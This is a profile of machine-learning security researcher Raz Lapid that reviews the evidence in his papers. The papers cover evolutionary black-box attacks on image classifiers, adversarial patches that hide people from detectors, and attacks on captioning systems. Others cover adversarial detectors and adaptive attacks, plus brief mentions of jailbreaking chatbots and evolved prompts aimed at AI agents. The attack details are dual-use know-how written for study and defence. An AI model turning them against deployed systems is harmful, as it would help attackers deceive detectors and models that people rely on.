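# Raz Lapid: research on attacking and defending machine-learning systems

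## Career, employers and collaborators

Raz Lapid is an Israeli computer scientist who studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail. Most of this work concerns neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many internal values called weights. Lapid has published attacks on image classifiers, object detectors, image-captioning systems and chatbots, and has built detectors meant to catch such attacks. Many of the earlier papers use evolutionary algorithms, which improve candidate solutions over many generations, to find inputs that a network gets wrong.

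By May 2026 Lapid was a Staff AI Security Researcher at Intuit, the American financial-software company. The title comes from Lapid's personal website, which also lists three computer science degrees from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Beer-Sheva: a B.Sc. (2016–2020), an M.Sc. with honours (2020–2021) and a direct-track Ph.D. (2021–2024). Moshe Sipper, a computer science professor there, advised the M.Sc. and Ph.D., which both covered AI safety, deep learning and evolutionary computation.

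Between the university and Intuit, Lapid worked at DeepKeep, a Tel Aviv company that sells security for AI systems. The affiliations on Lapid's papers give rough dates for this period. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022), from August 2022, lists only the university. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023), a March 2023 preprint about printed patterns that hide people from cameras, lists both the university and DeepKeep. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) no longer lists the university for Lapid, which fits a doctorate finished in 2024. *On the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Image Compression to Bit-Flip Errors* (Vaisman, Pomerants and Lapid, 2026), published in April 2026, still lists DeepKeep. The move to Intuit may therefore date from the spring of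 2026, but it could have come earlier, because authors often give the affiliation under which they did the work.

### DeepKeep and the Trust.AI consortium

Rony Ohayon founded DeepKeep in 2021. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's company entry, *deepkeep*, its products detect attacks on machine-learning systems as they happen, assess weaknesses and harden models, for customers in finance, insurance, security and the car industry. The entry lists 33 employees, while an EU project description lists 24. In May 2024 DeepKeep announced a $10 million seed round led by Awz Ventures, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *DeepKeep raises $10M in seed funding for GenAI* (2024). It was also in the first cohort of a start-up hub that Awz runs with the research directorate of Israel's defence ministry.

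DeepKeep then received funding from the EIC Accelerator, an EU scheme for young technology companies. The project description on CORDIS, *A new platform for safer AI models for physical applications*, covers security for language models, computer vision and machines that sense their surroundings. Lapid co-wrote all three papers listed on CORDIS's results page, *DeepKeep Safeguards AI Applications Across LLM, Vision, Spatial Sensing, Human-Machine Interaction*. One concerns hidden triggers in image generators, another a way to steer the behaviour of a type of language model, and the third excessively long chatbot answers. DeepKeep sells protection against failures of this kind, so it had a commercial interest in showing that they matter, which is a reason to read the experiments closely but hardly one to dismiss them.

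The university and the company also both belonged to Trust.AI, a research consortium that the Israel Innovation Authority funds to work on attacks against AI and on confidence in AI systems. BUFFERZONE (2024), a security firm that joined that February, listed DeepKeep and the defence company Elbit Systems among the industrial members and Ben-Gurion University among the academic ones. Sipper's share was a $376,000 grant for 2022–2025 to work on attacks and defences for computer vision and for models that use tabular data. *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) surveys eight projects from Sipper's group, four of which Lapid co-wrote, and acknowledges partial funding from Trust.AI.

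### Collaborators

Sipper is by far Lapid's most frequent co-author. Sipper co-wrote twelve of the seventeen papers on Lapid's site, including every one the site dates to 2024 or earlier, but none of the four from 2026. Lapid is first author on most of the early papers and last author, usually the senior position, on three of the four from 2026.

Sipper's background explains much about the early papers. On the website page *Research*, Sipper lists gold awards in 2011 and 2013 for evolved programs that play the card game FreeCell, from a competition for machine results that rival human ones. A smaller grant, for 2023–2024, has the title "Evolutionary-Based Adversarial Attacks". The same page names Lapid among some forty graduate students, and several of the others became Lapid's co-authors:

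- Zvika Haramaty worked on the August 2022 attack on image classifiers.
- Snir Vitrack Tamam shared first authorship with Lapid on a study of explanation maps, pictures that mark which pixels mattered to a network's decision. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, changed these maps at will while leaving the network's answer almost untouched.
- Tal Alter shared first authorship with Lapid on a robustness study of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a newer type of neural network.
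- Eylon Mizrahi led the 2025 work on detecting manipulated images.

Lapid has published with DeepKeep colleagues since 2024. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), by Lapid, Almog Dubin and Sipper, describes a method for training detectors to withstand attackers who know about them. *BenchOverflow* (2026), the study of overlong answers, is by Erin Feiglin, Nir Hutnik and Lapid, who all give DeepKeep as their affiliation. ML Anthology's author page, *Lapid, Raz*, lists Ohayon, the company's founder, as a co-author of a 2024 paper about attacks on deepfake detectors. It also lists Ron Langberg as a co-author, with Lapid and Sipper, of a 2024 paper on jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

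Amit Vaisman and Gal Pomerants, of the Technion, led the April 2026 paper, whose subject is quite different from the rest. It examines what happens to a compressed image when a noisy connection, failing memory or an attacker flips some of its bits. One recent compression method, Turbo-DDCM, stores instructions that steer an image generator back to the original picture. At each step, the file encodes which few noise patterns to combine as a single number. With eight patterns and three to choose, the number 0 stands for patterns 0, 1 and 2. Flipping its leading bit changes it to 32, which stands for patterns 1, 4 and 7.

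Vaisman and colleagues stored each pattern's number separately, so that one flipped bit spoils at most one pattern. This makes compression somewhat less efficient, but at an error rate of one bit in a thousand, pictures had little damage, while every other method in the comparison failed. The test flipped bits independently, whereas errors on real channels often come in bursts.

### Adversarial examples and evolutionary search

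An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a version in which another label scores highest, without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation bound. Digital images commonly store pixel values from 0 to 255, so a bound of 6 permits only changes that a person would struggle to see. An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label, such as "cat" for a picture of a car, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

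The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change with a small change to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method, from 2015, changes every pixel once in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back within the allowed change whenever a step exceeds it.

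A black-box attacker sees only a model's inputs and outputs, and learns about the model by sending it queries. If the model returns a score for each label, the attacker can tell when a change has lowered the correct label's score, even if the model still chooses that label. If it returns only the final label, the attacker learns very little from most attempts. Lapid and colleagues call these the "light" and "dark" versions of the black box, and their own attack needs the light one. In a gray-box attack, which falls between white-box and black-box, the attacker knows part of the system.

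Lapid and Sipper justify studying black-box attacks by arguing that white-box access is usually unrealistic. That is fair for a model behind a company's interface, but less so for the many models whose developers publish the weights. An attacker can also sometimes build a substitute model, attack it using gradients, and hope the attack also works on the real target.

Evolutionary search does not use the gradient. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates, which for an attack could be a few dozen altered copies of one photograph, and gives each a fitness, a score for how well it does the job. Selection then picks parents, favouring the fitter candidates. This is often done by tournament, which means drawing a handful of candidates at random and keeping the best. Recombination, or crossover, builds offspring from pieces of two parents, for instance by swapping a stretch of pixels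 between them. Mutation adds random changes. The offspring become the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a candidate succeeds or the search reaches a set limit. The search uses only the model's outputs, from which it computes fitness, so it suits a black box, but it can take many queries because the model has to process every new candidate.

### Evolving activation functions

One of Lapid's first papers used this kind of search for design rather than attack. In *Evolution of Activation Functions for Deep Learning-Based Image Classification*, Lapid and Sipper (2022) looked for better activation functions, the simple functions that a neural network applies to the output of its layers. Without them, a stack of layers is equivalent to a single linear operation, which can learn very little. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.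 However, a unit that receives only negative values permanently outputs zero, and if enough units "die" this way, the network gives the same output for every input. A variant, Leaky ReLU, lets a fraction of each negative value through.

Lapid and Sipper suspected that a network would do better with different activation functions at different depths, and allowed three, with one after the first layer, one for the middle layers and one near the output. They built candidates from ten existing activation functions and five operations (maximum, minimum, addition, subtraction and multiplication). In each generation the algorithm made four offspring of the current best candidate by mutation alone, without recombination, and kept the fittest. It measured fitness by training a network containing the candidate for three passes over 60% of the images and checking its accuracy on another 25%. The remaining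 15% were for the final test.

The new element was coevolution. Three populations of functions, one for each position in the network, evolved in parallel for 50 generations. The algorithm tested each candidate together with the previous generation's best functions from the other two populations, so a candidate scored well only if it worked well with them.

The experiments compared coevolution with a standard network, random search, evolving one activation function for the whole network, and evolving all three functions in a single population. They used four datasets of small greyscale images: two of handwritten digits, one of Japanese characters and one of clothing. Testing each dataset with two network designs, and with either ReLU or Leaky ReLU as the standard function, gave sixteen comparisons of twenty runs each. Coevolution had the highest average accuracy in seven comparisons, evolving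 three functions in one population in six, random search in two, the standard network in one, and evolving a single function in none.

Lapid and Sipper stress that other methods beat the standard network in fifteen of the sixteen comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the standard network faced four challengers each time and would have won only about three comparisons if all five methods had been equally good. Head-to-head, coevolution beat plain ReLU in seven comparisons out of eight but Leaky ReLU in only four out of eight, and those two never differed by more than 3.4 percentage points. Random search beat plain ReLU in all eight. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from giving up plain ReLU, and a designer could get a good part of it by switching to Leaky ReLU by hand.

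The largest gap in the results supports the same conclusion. On the Japanese characters, one type of network averaged 59.6% with ReLU and 94.8% with coevolved functions, but the same design reached 94.7% with Leaky ReLU. Some of the twenty ReLU runs probably collapsed, perhaps because their units died, and lowered the average.

The evidence for mixing functions is stronger. Fifteen of the sixteen winners, including the two from random search, had a separate function for each position. It is less clear that coevolution is the best way to find them, since it beat the single-population version by only nine comparisons to seven. Some of the functions it found were surprisingly simple. One of the three best sets for handwritten digits had an unusual function after the first layer and passed values through unchanged everywhere else, so the last six layers of a seven-layer network amounted to a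 single linear step.

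## Evolutionary attacks on image models

Lapid and colleagues released QuEry Attack (Query-Efficient Evolutionary Attack), an untargeted black-box attack on image classifiers, in August 2022 and published it in the journal *Algorithms* that October. The attack requires the network's score for every label and limits how much it changes the image.

### How QuEry Attack works

The algorithm ranks altered copies of a photograph by this fitness:

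fitness = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label + distance from the original

Lower values are better. The first two terms give the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, which is negative when the network misclassifies the image. The last term is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Lapid and colleagues added it because most of the images they evolved used the full permitted change, and they wanted to favour images closer to the original.

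In a hypothetical example, a network gives an altered photograph of a car a score of 5.0 for "car" and 4.2 for "truck", the highest-scoring other class. The photograph is at a distance of 0.6 from the original, so its fitness is 5.0 − 4.2 + 0.6 = 1.4. An offspring scores 4.0 for "car" and 4.6 for "truck" at a distance of 0.9, so its fitness is 4.0 − 4.6 + 0.9 = 0.3, which is better because it is lower. The search stops because "truck" now outscores "car", which means the network misclassifies the offspring.

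The algorithm has to check the label separately because fitness alone does not show whether an attack has worked. A candidate with scores of 4.3 and 4.2 at a distance of 0.1 would have a fitness of 0.2, better than the offspring's 0.3, but the network would still classify it as a car. The penalty influences which candidates become parents, but the search stops at the first success and never goes on to make that image less conspicuous.

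The population has 70 candidates. Each starts as a copy of the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, which shift each colour channel up or down by the maximum allowed. The stripes come from Square Attack, an earlier black-box method. Its developers found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, are especially vulnerable to them.

If no striped copy fools the network, the algorithm carries the best one into the next generation unchanged and fills the other 69 places in 23 rounds. In each round, it picks two parents by tournaments of 25 candidates and swaps a stretch of pixels between them to produce two offspring. It then adds one of the offspring unchanged, along with mutated copies of both.

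Mutation picks a square at random and pushes all its pixels to the upper or lower limit of the bound, separately for each colour channel. The square initially covers a tenth of the image. Its area halves after 40 queries, again after 200 and 800, and at intervals after that, so the search moves from coarse changes to fine ones. This schedule also comes from Square Attack.

### The comparison with other attacks

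Lapid and colleagues drew 200 correctly classified images each from ImageNet (photographs), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten categories) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They attacked three network designs, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and a small network of their own on MNIST. Each attack could use up to 84,000 queries per ImageNet image and 42,000 per image from the other two datasets.

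They compared QuEry Attack with two methods. Square Attack keeps a single altered image, tries random squares on it and retains those that help. AdversarialPSO moves a swarm of candidates towards the best positions found so far. At a bound of 6, the tightest in the study, QuEry Attack and Square Attack had these success rates and median numbers of queries:

| Dataset and network | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
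|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5%, 276 queries | 99.0%, 263 queries |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 queries | 99.0%, 248 queries |
| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 100%, 77 queries | 100%, 86 queries |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0%, 428 queries | 95.5%, 776 queries |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0%, 565 queries | 87.0%, 449 queries |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16-BN | 95.5%, 741 queries | 88.5%, 890 queries |

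The figures are the same in the preprint and the journal version. Lapid and colleagues are a little more modest in the journal, where they call the rival attacks "commonly used" instead of "state-of-the-art", but in both versions they claim better success rates and query counts. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper made a stronger claim in their entry to a competition for human-competitive results, where they described past achievements as either white-box or "of far lesser quality".

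The results support a weaker claim. Across all networks and bounds, there are 26 comparisons between QuEry Attack and Square Attack. QuEry Attack had a higher success rate in 17, the same rate in eight and a lower rate in one, and its median number of queries was lower in 24. Its lead was consistent but often narrow. On ImageNet at bound 6, its success rate was at most one percentage point higher, or two images out of 200.

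QuEry Attack's lead is wider on CIFAR-10, but the Square Attack figures there may be unreliable. Against Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate fell from 95.5% at a bound of 6 to 89.5% at a bound of 24. A looser bound should make an attack easier, because every image allowed at 6 is also allowed at 24. Something in the settings or the software probably reduced Square Attack's success rate. If so, the comparison overstates QuEry Attack's lead.

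The comparison with AdversarialPSO is weaker still. Because of technical difficulties, Lapid and colleagues could run it only on the networks its developers had intended, which were Inception-v3 for ImageNet and the developers' own networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They then copied the results into the rows for the other networks. The only like-for-like test is therefore Inception-v3 on ImageNet, where QuEry Attack won at every bound, by 99.5% to 95% at bound 6. On CIFAR-10 at bound 6, AdversarialPSO reached 94.5%, against 91.0% for QuEry Attack on Inception-v3, with about half the queries, but this is weak evidence for either attack because they faced different networks.

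### How much evolution contributed

The starting population had 70 candidates, so a median below 70 queries means that for about half the images or more, one of the striped copies fooled the network before any selection, crossover or mutation. The median was below 70 in 18 of the 26 combinations of network and bound. At bounds of 18 and 24 it was often a single query, so the first striped copy was usually enough. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that the stripes "proved highly potent" and that a good starting pattern matters a great deal.

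QuEry Attack relied more on evolution in the other eight combinations, mostly at bound 6. These give a better test of what evolution adds, because QuEry Attack and Square Attack use the same stripes and the same kind of squares, and differ mainly in that QuEry Attack evolves a population while Square Attack improves a single image. QuEry Attack had the higher success rate in six of the eight and needed fewer queries in six. Evolution seems to have improved slightly on random search, but the doubts about how well Square Attack was running apply here too.

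### Defended networks

Some defences process an image before classification so that an attacker cannot calculate a useful gradient. QuEry Attack does not use gradients, so Lapid and colleagues expected it to get past these defences. They tested it against three of them on Inception-v3: JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. At bound 6, the attack succeeded on at least 93.5% of images against each defence.

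On CIFAR-10, all three defences made the attack easier. Without a defence, it succeeded on 91.0% of images with a median of 428 queries. With smoothing, it succeeded on 99.0% with a median of six queries, probably because blurring such small pictures lowered the classifier's confidence. Only JPEG compression on ImageNet raised the median, from 276 queries to 311. These results show that the attack does not depend on gradients, but they are little evidence of how well it would work against a good defence.

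Adversarial training is a more serious obstacle, because developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly, usually up to a chosen bound. Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on two such networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of images at a bound of 6 and 98.0% at 12. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 85.0% at a bound of 12 and 94.5% at 18. They concluded that the attack breaks "strongly defended models".

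The article does not state the bounds used to train the networks. RobustBench's standard tests use 4 for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10, and if the training did too, all four attacks exceeded the bounds the networks were meant to withstand. In that case, their success would not show that adversarial training fails within its intended range. Adversarial training also raised the median number of queries the attack needed, to 1,187 at bound 6 on ImageNet, compared with 77 to 276 for the ordinary networks.

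Lapid and colleagues also tested, on three pairs of ImageNet networks, whether images made to fool one network would fool the other. When changes to the images were bounded at 24, between 59% and 90% of the images also fooled the second network. At a bound of 6, only 12.5% to 28.5% did, so attacks this subtle mostly have to be made on the target network itself.

### The complaint about research code

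Lapid and colleagues also had trouble with attacks other than AdversarialPSO. They write that they lost days, and then weeks, to buggy programs and broken links while looking for attacks to compare with their own. They also found that many researchers compared attacks that worked under different rules, such as white-box and black-box attacks, or attacks that measured the size of a change to the image differently. They asked other researchers to publish code that runs and to agree on common baselines.

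The complaint is reasonable and helps explain the flaws in their own comparison. They also admit that they chose the attack's settings by limited trial and error, because they spent most of their computing time on the experiments themselves.

### Four other studies of image models

Lapid co-wrote four other papers on weaknesses of image models in these years. Two present black-box attacks that use evolution, one presents a gray-box attack that uses gradients, and one tests a new type of network with existing attacks.

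*Foiling Explanations* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023) presents a black-box attack that uses no model internals but requires a system that returns an explanation map with each answer. Tamam and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to the current image and moves it in the direction that worked best on average. The method has no crossover and in effect estimates a gradient from queries alone. Its fitness function combines the gap between the image's explanation map and that of a different picture with the gap between the network's outputs before and after the change. They ran the attack on 100 pairs of images for each combination of dataset, network and explanation method, with 50,000 queries per pair. The predicted label never changed. Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the average gap to the target map shrank by only a quarter to a third,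 while the change to the image kept growing. Tamam and colleagues set no threshold for success, and note that a smaller gap did not always make the false map more convincing.

The other black-box attack also uses evolution strategies. It hides people from object detectors, which are programs that draw boxes around things in a picture. *Patch of Invisibility*, by Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, evolves the roughly 120 numbers from which an image generator produces a patch, rather than its pixels, so that the patch looks natural. Patches have higher fitness if they lower the detector's confidence that it sees a person. On the detector Tiny-YOLOv3, the attack lowered average precision for people (a score out of 100 that reflects both missed people and false alarms) from 100 to 23.2, while the next-best black-box attack lowered it to 41.6. The 23.2 comes from the best of eight settings, but even the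 worst of the eight beat every rival black-box attack on all five detectors.

This study also has better evidence than QuEry Attack that evolution helps. On Tiny-YOLOv3, combining an evolution strategy with a generator worked better than using either without the other. Random search using the same kind of generator got no lower than 68.2, and an evolution strategy working directly on pixels got no lower than 77.7. The main limit is that Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper pasted the patches into photographs digitally. The current version of the paper leaves real-world tests to future work, although Lapid's website describes the patches as "physically" fooling detectors.

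The gray-box attack in *I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) uses gradients rather than evolution. It targets a system that writes captions for images, in which an encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers and a language model turns these into a sentence. The attacker needs only the encoder, and uses its gradients to alter the picture so that its numbers differ as much as possible from the original's. In one example, the system described the couple in the painting *American Gothic* as a table of stuffed animals. Lapid and Sipper tested the attack on 1,000 photographs, using a separate model to rate how well each caption fit its picture. Changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range, or about 26 on the scale of 0 to 255, lowered the average rating from 0.314 to 0.155.

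Larger changes did not lower the rating further. The ratings before the attack ranged from 0.273 to 0.364 across the bounds, so the tests probably used different photographs, which makes the bounds hard to compare. The altered pictures also fooled a copy of the system running on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An attacker who finds that a commercial product uses a public encoder may therefore not need to query the product, provided its developers have not retrained the encoder.

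The fourth paper, *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), tests existing attacks on networks that learn a curve for each connection, whereas ordinary networks learn a single weight. In theory, using these simple curves could make a network's output change more smoothly, so small alterations would be less likely to have large effects. The study compared the two types of network at three sizes on six image datasets. It used both white-box and black-box attacks, and only one of the black-box attacks was evolutionary.

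Small and medium Kolmogorov–Arnold networks were not consistently more robust than ordinary networks, but large ones were markedly more robust. The small and medium fully connected versions, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, did worse than ordinary networks against the stronger white-box attacks. In the fully connected designs, the small networks had one hidden layer, the medium two and the large eleven, so the large networks' advantage might come from depth rather than overall size. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) is a later benchmark for the robustness of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks.

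### Evolutionary attacks since then

All these results come from an earlier period of the field. The three networks in the main QuEry Attack tests were already well established in 2022. Vision transformers, a newer design, had begun to outperform them, but Lapid and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test these and left them to future work. The article has had a modest influence, with seven Scopus citations according to the university's record.

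Researchers have continued to develop evolutionary attacks on image models, often giving the attacker less information. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks*, Duwe (2026) considers models that return only a label. QuEry Attack's fitness function cannot work on these models because it subtracts scores, which they don't return. Duwe's version of an evolution strategy chooses its queries selectively, which allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

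*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues, traces a shift in research from altering images to evolving prompts, documents and attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Some attacks evolve text to plant among the documents that a chatbot consults. Others evolve instructions and score them by what an agent then does with its tools. Evolution suits these problems because words and actions are discrete choices, for which an attacker often has no usable gradient. The survey mentions QuEry Attack only once, in a passage on how researchers measure image attacks, and discusses the jailbreak paper that Lapid co-wrote more.

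Dong and colleagues also find it difficult to tell how much evolution contributes to these attacks. Studies often change the fitness function, the representation of candidates and the number of queries at once, and few make controlled comparisons with other black-box searches. QuEry Attack comes fairly close to such a comparison because of what it shares with Square Attack. The gain was small there but large in the patch study. Dong and colleagues call for a common benchmark that compares methods under the same search budget, much as Lapid and colleagues did in 2022.

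## Detecting manipulated images and tampered image generators

Lapid has also worked on detecting attacks. An adversarial detector is a separate model that flags inputs someone may have altered to make the main model misclassify them. The system can then reject a flagged input or pass it to a person. Developers do not have to change the main model, so its accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

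However, the detector is usually a neural network too, so it has adversarial examples of its own. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such attacks to get past ten published detection methods.

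### Training a detector on adaptive attacks

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid and colleagues first showed that an ordinary detector can fail badly. They trained detectors with six standard network designs on clean images and on images altered by projected gradient descent to fool only the classifier. The images came from CIFAR-10, SVHN (a set of house-number photographs), and 50 ImageNet categories. The perturbation bound was 16.

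They then tried two adaptive attacks that Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021. These attacks try to fool the classifier and the detector at once, but a change that helps against the classifier can make the detector more likely to flag the image. The selective attack therefore targets only whichever model it has not yet fooled. The orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal.

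Lapid and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a random altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Against the ordinary attack, all eighteen combinations of design and dataset scored 1.00. Against the orthogonal attack, fifteen of them scored 0.00, which means that practically every altered image got a lower suspicion score than every clean one.

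Their remedy, RADAR, applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Use the orthogonal attack to alter a copy of each one, aiming at the classifier and the current detector together.
3. Mix the altered and clean images and label them accordingly.
4. Adjust the detector's weights so that it labels the mixture more accurately, and leave the classifier alone.
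5. Repeat with the next batch, for 20 passes through the training data.

Each round of attacks targets the detector as it then stands, so the training examples change as it improves. The table gives the average share of adaptive attacks that fooled both models, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images by mistake:

| Dataset | Orthogonal attack, before and after RADAR | Selective attack, before and after RADAR |
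|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84%, 1% | 85%, 2% |
| SVHN | 98%, 0% | 98%, 0% |
| ImageNet (50 categories) | 98%, 0% | 99%, 0% |

The AUC rose to at least 0.94 in every test. Most detectors also scored 0.99 or more when they protected a classifier they had not trained with. At a bound of 8, RADAR withstood 99.8% of orthogonal attacks. The best of four rival defences withstood 89.8%, and the other three withstood none.

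These results are striking, but the attacks tested were probably weaker than they could have been. When Lapid and colleagues tightened the perturbation bound, the attacks generally succeeded more often, in up to 17% of cases. A looser bound should make an attack easier, so this pattern is backwards, as it was in the Square Attack results on CIFAR-10. The searches must have missed images that would have worked, possibly because a single step could move a pixel by almost half the permitted change, making the search coarse.

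Lapid and colleagues also observed that after RADAR training the attacks stopped making progress within a few steps, which they took as a sign of resilience. It could also mean that images capable of fooling the detector still existed, but its gradients no longer helped the attacks find them. An attack that does not use gradients, such as Lapid's own QuEry Attack, would help distinguish these explanations, but the study used only gradient-based attacks.

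The paper also concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy on clean and on altered images, because the classifier stays the same. This is true of the classifier but not of the whole system, because the detector flags one clean image in twenty at the setting in the table.

### Three other kinds of detector

RADAR's detectors examine only the image itself. Lapid co-wrote three other detection papers that use different kinds of evidence. *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues, 2024) uses explanation maps, Mizrahi and colleagues use the classifier's inner layers, and *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of known attacks.

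| Study | What the detector examines | What it needs in advance | Main result | Adaptive attack tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinhasov and colleagues | A face and its explanation map | Fakes altered by one kind of attack | 87.5% average accuracy | Yes, and it often succeeded |
| Mizrahi and colleagues | The classifier's intermediate layers | Clean images only | Average F1 scores of 84.6 to 95.5 at a bound of 16 | No |
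| Kazoom and colleagues | Similarity to known patches | A database of patches | Up to 98% accuracy | No |

The first of these protects deepfake detectors, which label a face as real or fake. Attackers can alter a fake so that it passes as real. One detector in the study recognised 99.8% of fake frames before any attack and at most 1% afterwards. Whenever the detector calls a face real, the system maps which pixels led to that answer, and a second network checks the face and the map together for signs of an attack. The idea is that the pixels that make an altered fake pass as real may differ from those that matter in a genuine face.

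Pinhasov and colleagues trained the second network on only one attack, projected gradient descent, using frames from 50 videos. They tested it against that attack and four others on ten different videos. With the best type of map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, accuracy ranged from 62.3% to 99.6%, depending on the attack and the deepfake detector.

The researchers tested whether the maps were useful by replacing them with black images. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 89.2% with one deepfake detector and from 90.6% to 53.1% with the other. This shows that the network relied on the maps, but any network is likely to do worse without an input it was trained to use. Training another network on the faces alone would have been a fairer comparison.

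Mizrahi and colleagues used no attack examples in training. They attached small auxiliary networks to the layers of an already trained classifier and trained these networks on clean images, so that images of the same class formed a tight cluster at each layer and different classes moved apart. An altered image tends to stray from the clusters as it passes through the layers. An existing detection method then uses the clustered data to decide whether to flag the image.

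They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of altered images that a detector catches with the share of flagged images that were in fact altered. Their method raised the average scores of both detection methods they combined it with. One of these, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the stored data, gained about five points for every kind of attack at a bound of 16.

The auxiliary networks mainly made the other method, deep neural rejection, more consistent. Without them, it scored about 99 on ImageNet against three of the four attacks when it guarded either of two convolutional networks, but only about 66 when it guarded a vision transformer. A detector would score roughly 66 by flagging every image in a test with equal numbers of clean and altered images. With the auxiliary networks, the transformer's scores against those attacks rose above 96, while those for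 the convolutional networks fell to between 80 and 96.

The comparison with a third method, feature squeezing, is less reliable. That method scored as low as 2.7, although Mizrahi and colleagues say they chose the threshold with the best F1 score for each test. A threshold that flagged everything would have scored far higher, so something probably went wrong. Choosing thresholds this way also requires altered images, so the scores show what each method could do with ideal settings.

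Kazoom and colleagues developed a system to detect adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns confined to one part of a picture. They built a database of 3,500 examples, including some patches from *Patch of Invisibility*. The system divides a new image into a grid and looks for stored examples that resemble any of the squares. It then gives the closest matches to a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, and prompts it to determine whether the new image contains a patch.

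This method requires no training. Google's Gemini 2.0 was right 58% of the time with instructions alone and 98% of the time with examples of both patches and attacked images. The best open model in the study reached 95% with examples. Similarity alone, without a language model, reached at most 64% on the same collection.

That collection had 400 images, half of them with patches. One of the two methods used to make the test patches had also supplied patches for the database, so part of the test measured how well the system recognized a kind of attack already represented there. A second collection had 873 photographs, all containing real printed patches. A system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on it, so the results don't measure false alarms.

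### Attackers who know about the detector

Of these three studies, only the one on deepfakes tried adaptive attacks. In the first attack, Pinhasov and colleagues targeted the deepfake detector and the second network together. The system caught fewer than 0.5% of the altered frames with XceptionNet as the deepfake detector. With EfficientNetB4ST, it caught 88.5% in a single-step attack but only 0.2% in a many-step attack.

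Their second adaptive attack was designed to fool the deepfake detector while keeping the explanation map close to the original. It almost always succeeded with XceptionNet and almost always failed with EfficientNetB4ST. These failures offer little protection, because an informed attacker could use the first method instead. Tamam and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can change explanation maps without changing a network's output, so a map is not independent evidence of tampering.

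Pinhasov and colleagues call such attacks unrealistic, because someone who uploads a video to a social network would not know how the site checks it. *Fortify the Guardian*, released a month later and also by Lapid and Sipper, argues nearly the opposite, that tests against uninformed attackers probably do not match reality, where sophisticated attackers know part of the defence. The second position is safer, particularly for a security product, which an attacker may be able to buy and study.

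The other two detectors have plausible weak points. An attacker with access to the auxiliary networks could try to push an image into the wrong class's cluster at every layer. An attacker could also try to evade the patch database with a patch that is unlike any stored there or that blends into the image. Kazoom and colleagues found that their system sometimes missed patches that matched a noisy background, and acknowledge that it needs a representative database. The accuracy they report and the F1 scores Mizrahi and colleagues report therefore apply to attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

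### How rare attacks change the scores

Even a detector that withstands adaptive attacks can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Take an invented example, in which a detector catches 95% of altered images and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. A website receives 100,000 images, of which one in 1,000 is altered:

- Of the 100 altered images, the detector flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 clean images, it flags 4,995.

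Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. Catching every altered image would hardly raise that share, since 100 of 5,095 is still about 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

On a test with equal numbers of clean and altered images, the same detector would have 95% accuracy and an F1 score of 95. On the website, its F1 score would be below 4. Balanced tests can show which of two detectors is better under the same conditions, but not how many of a detector's alarms would be correct in actual use.

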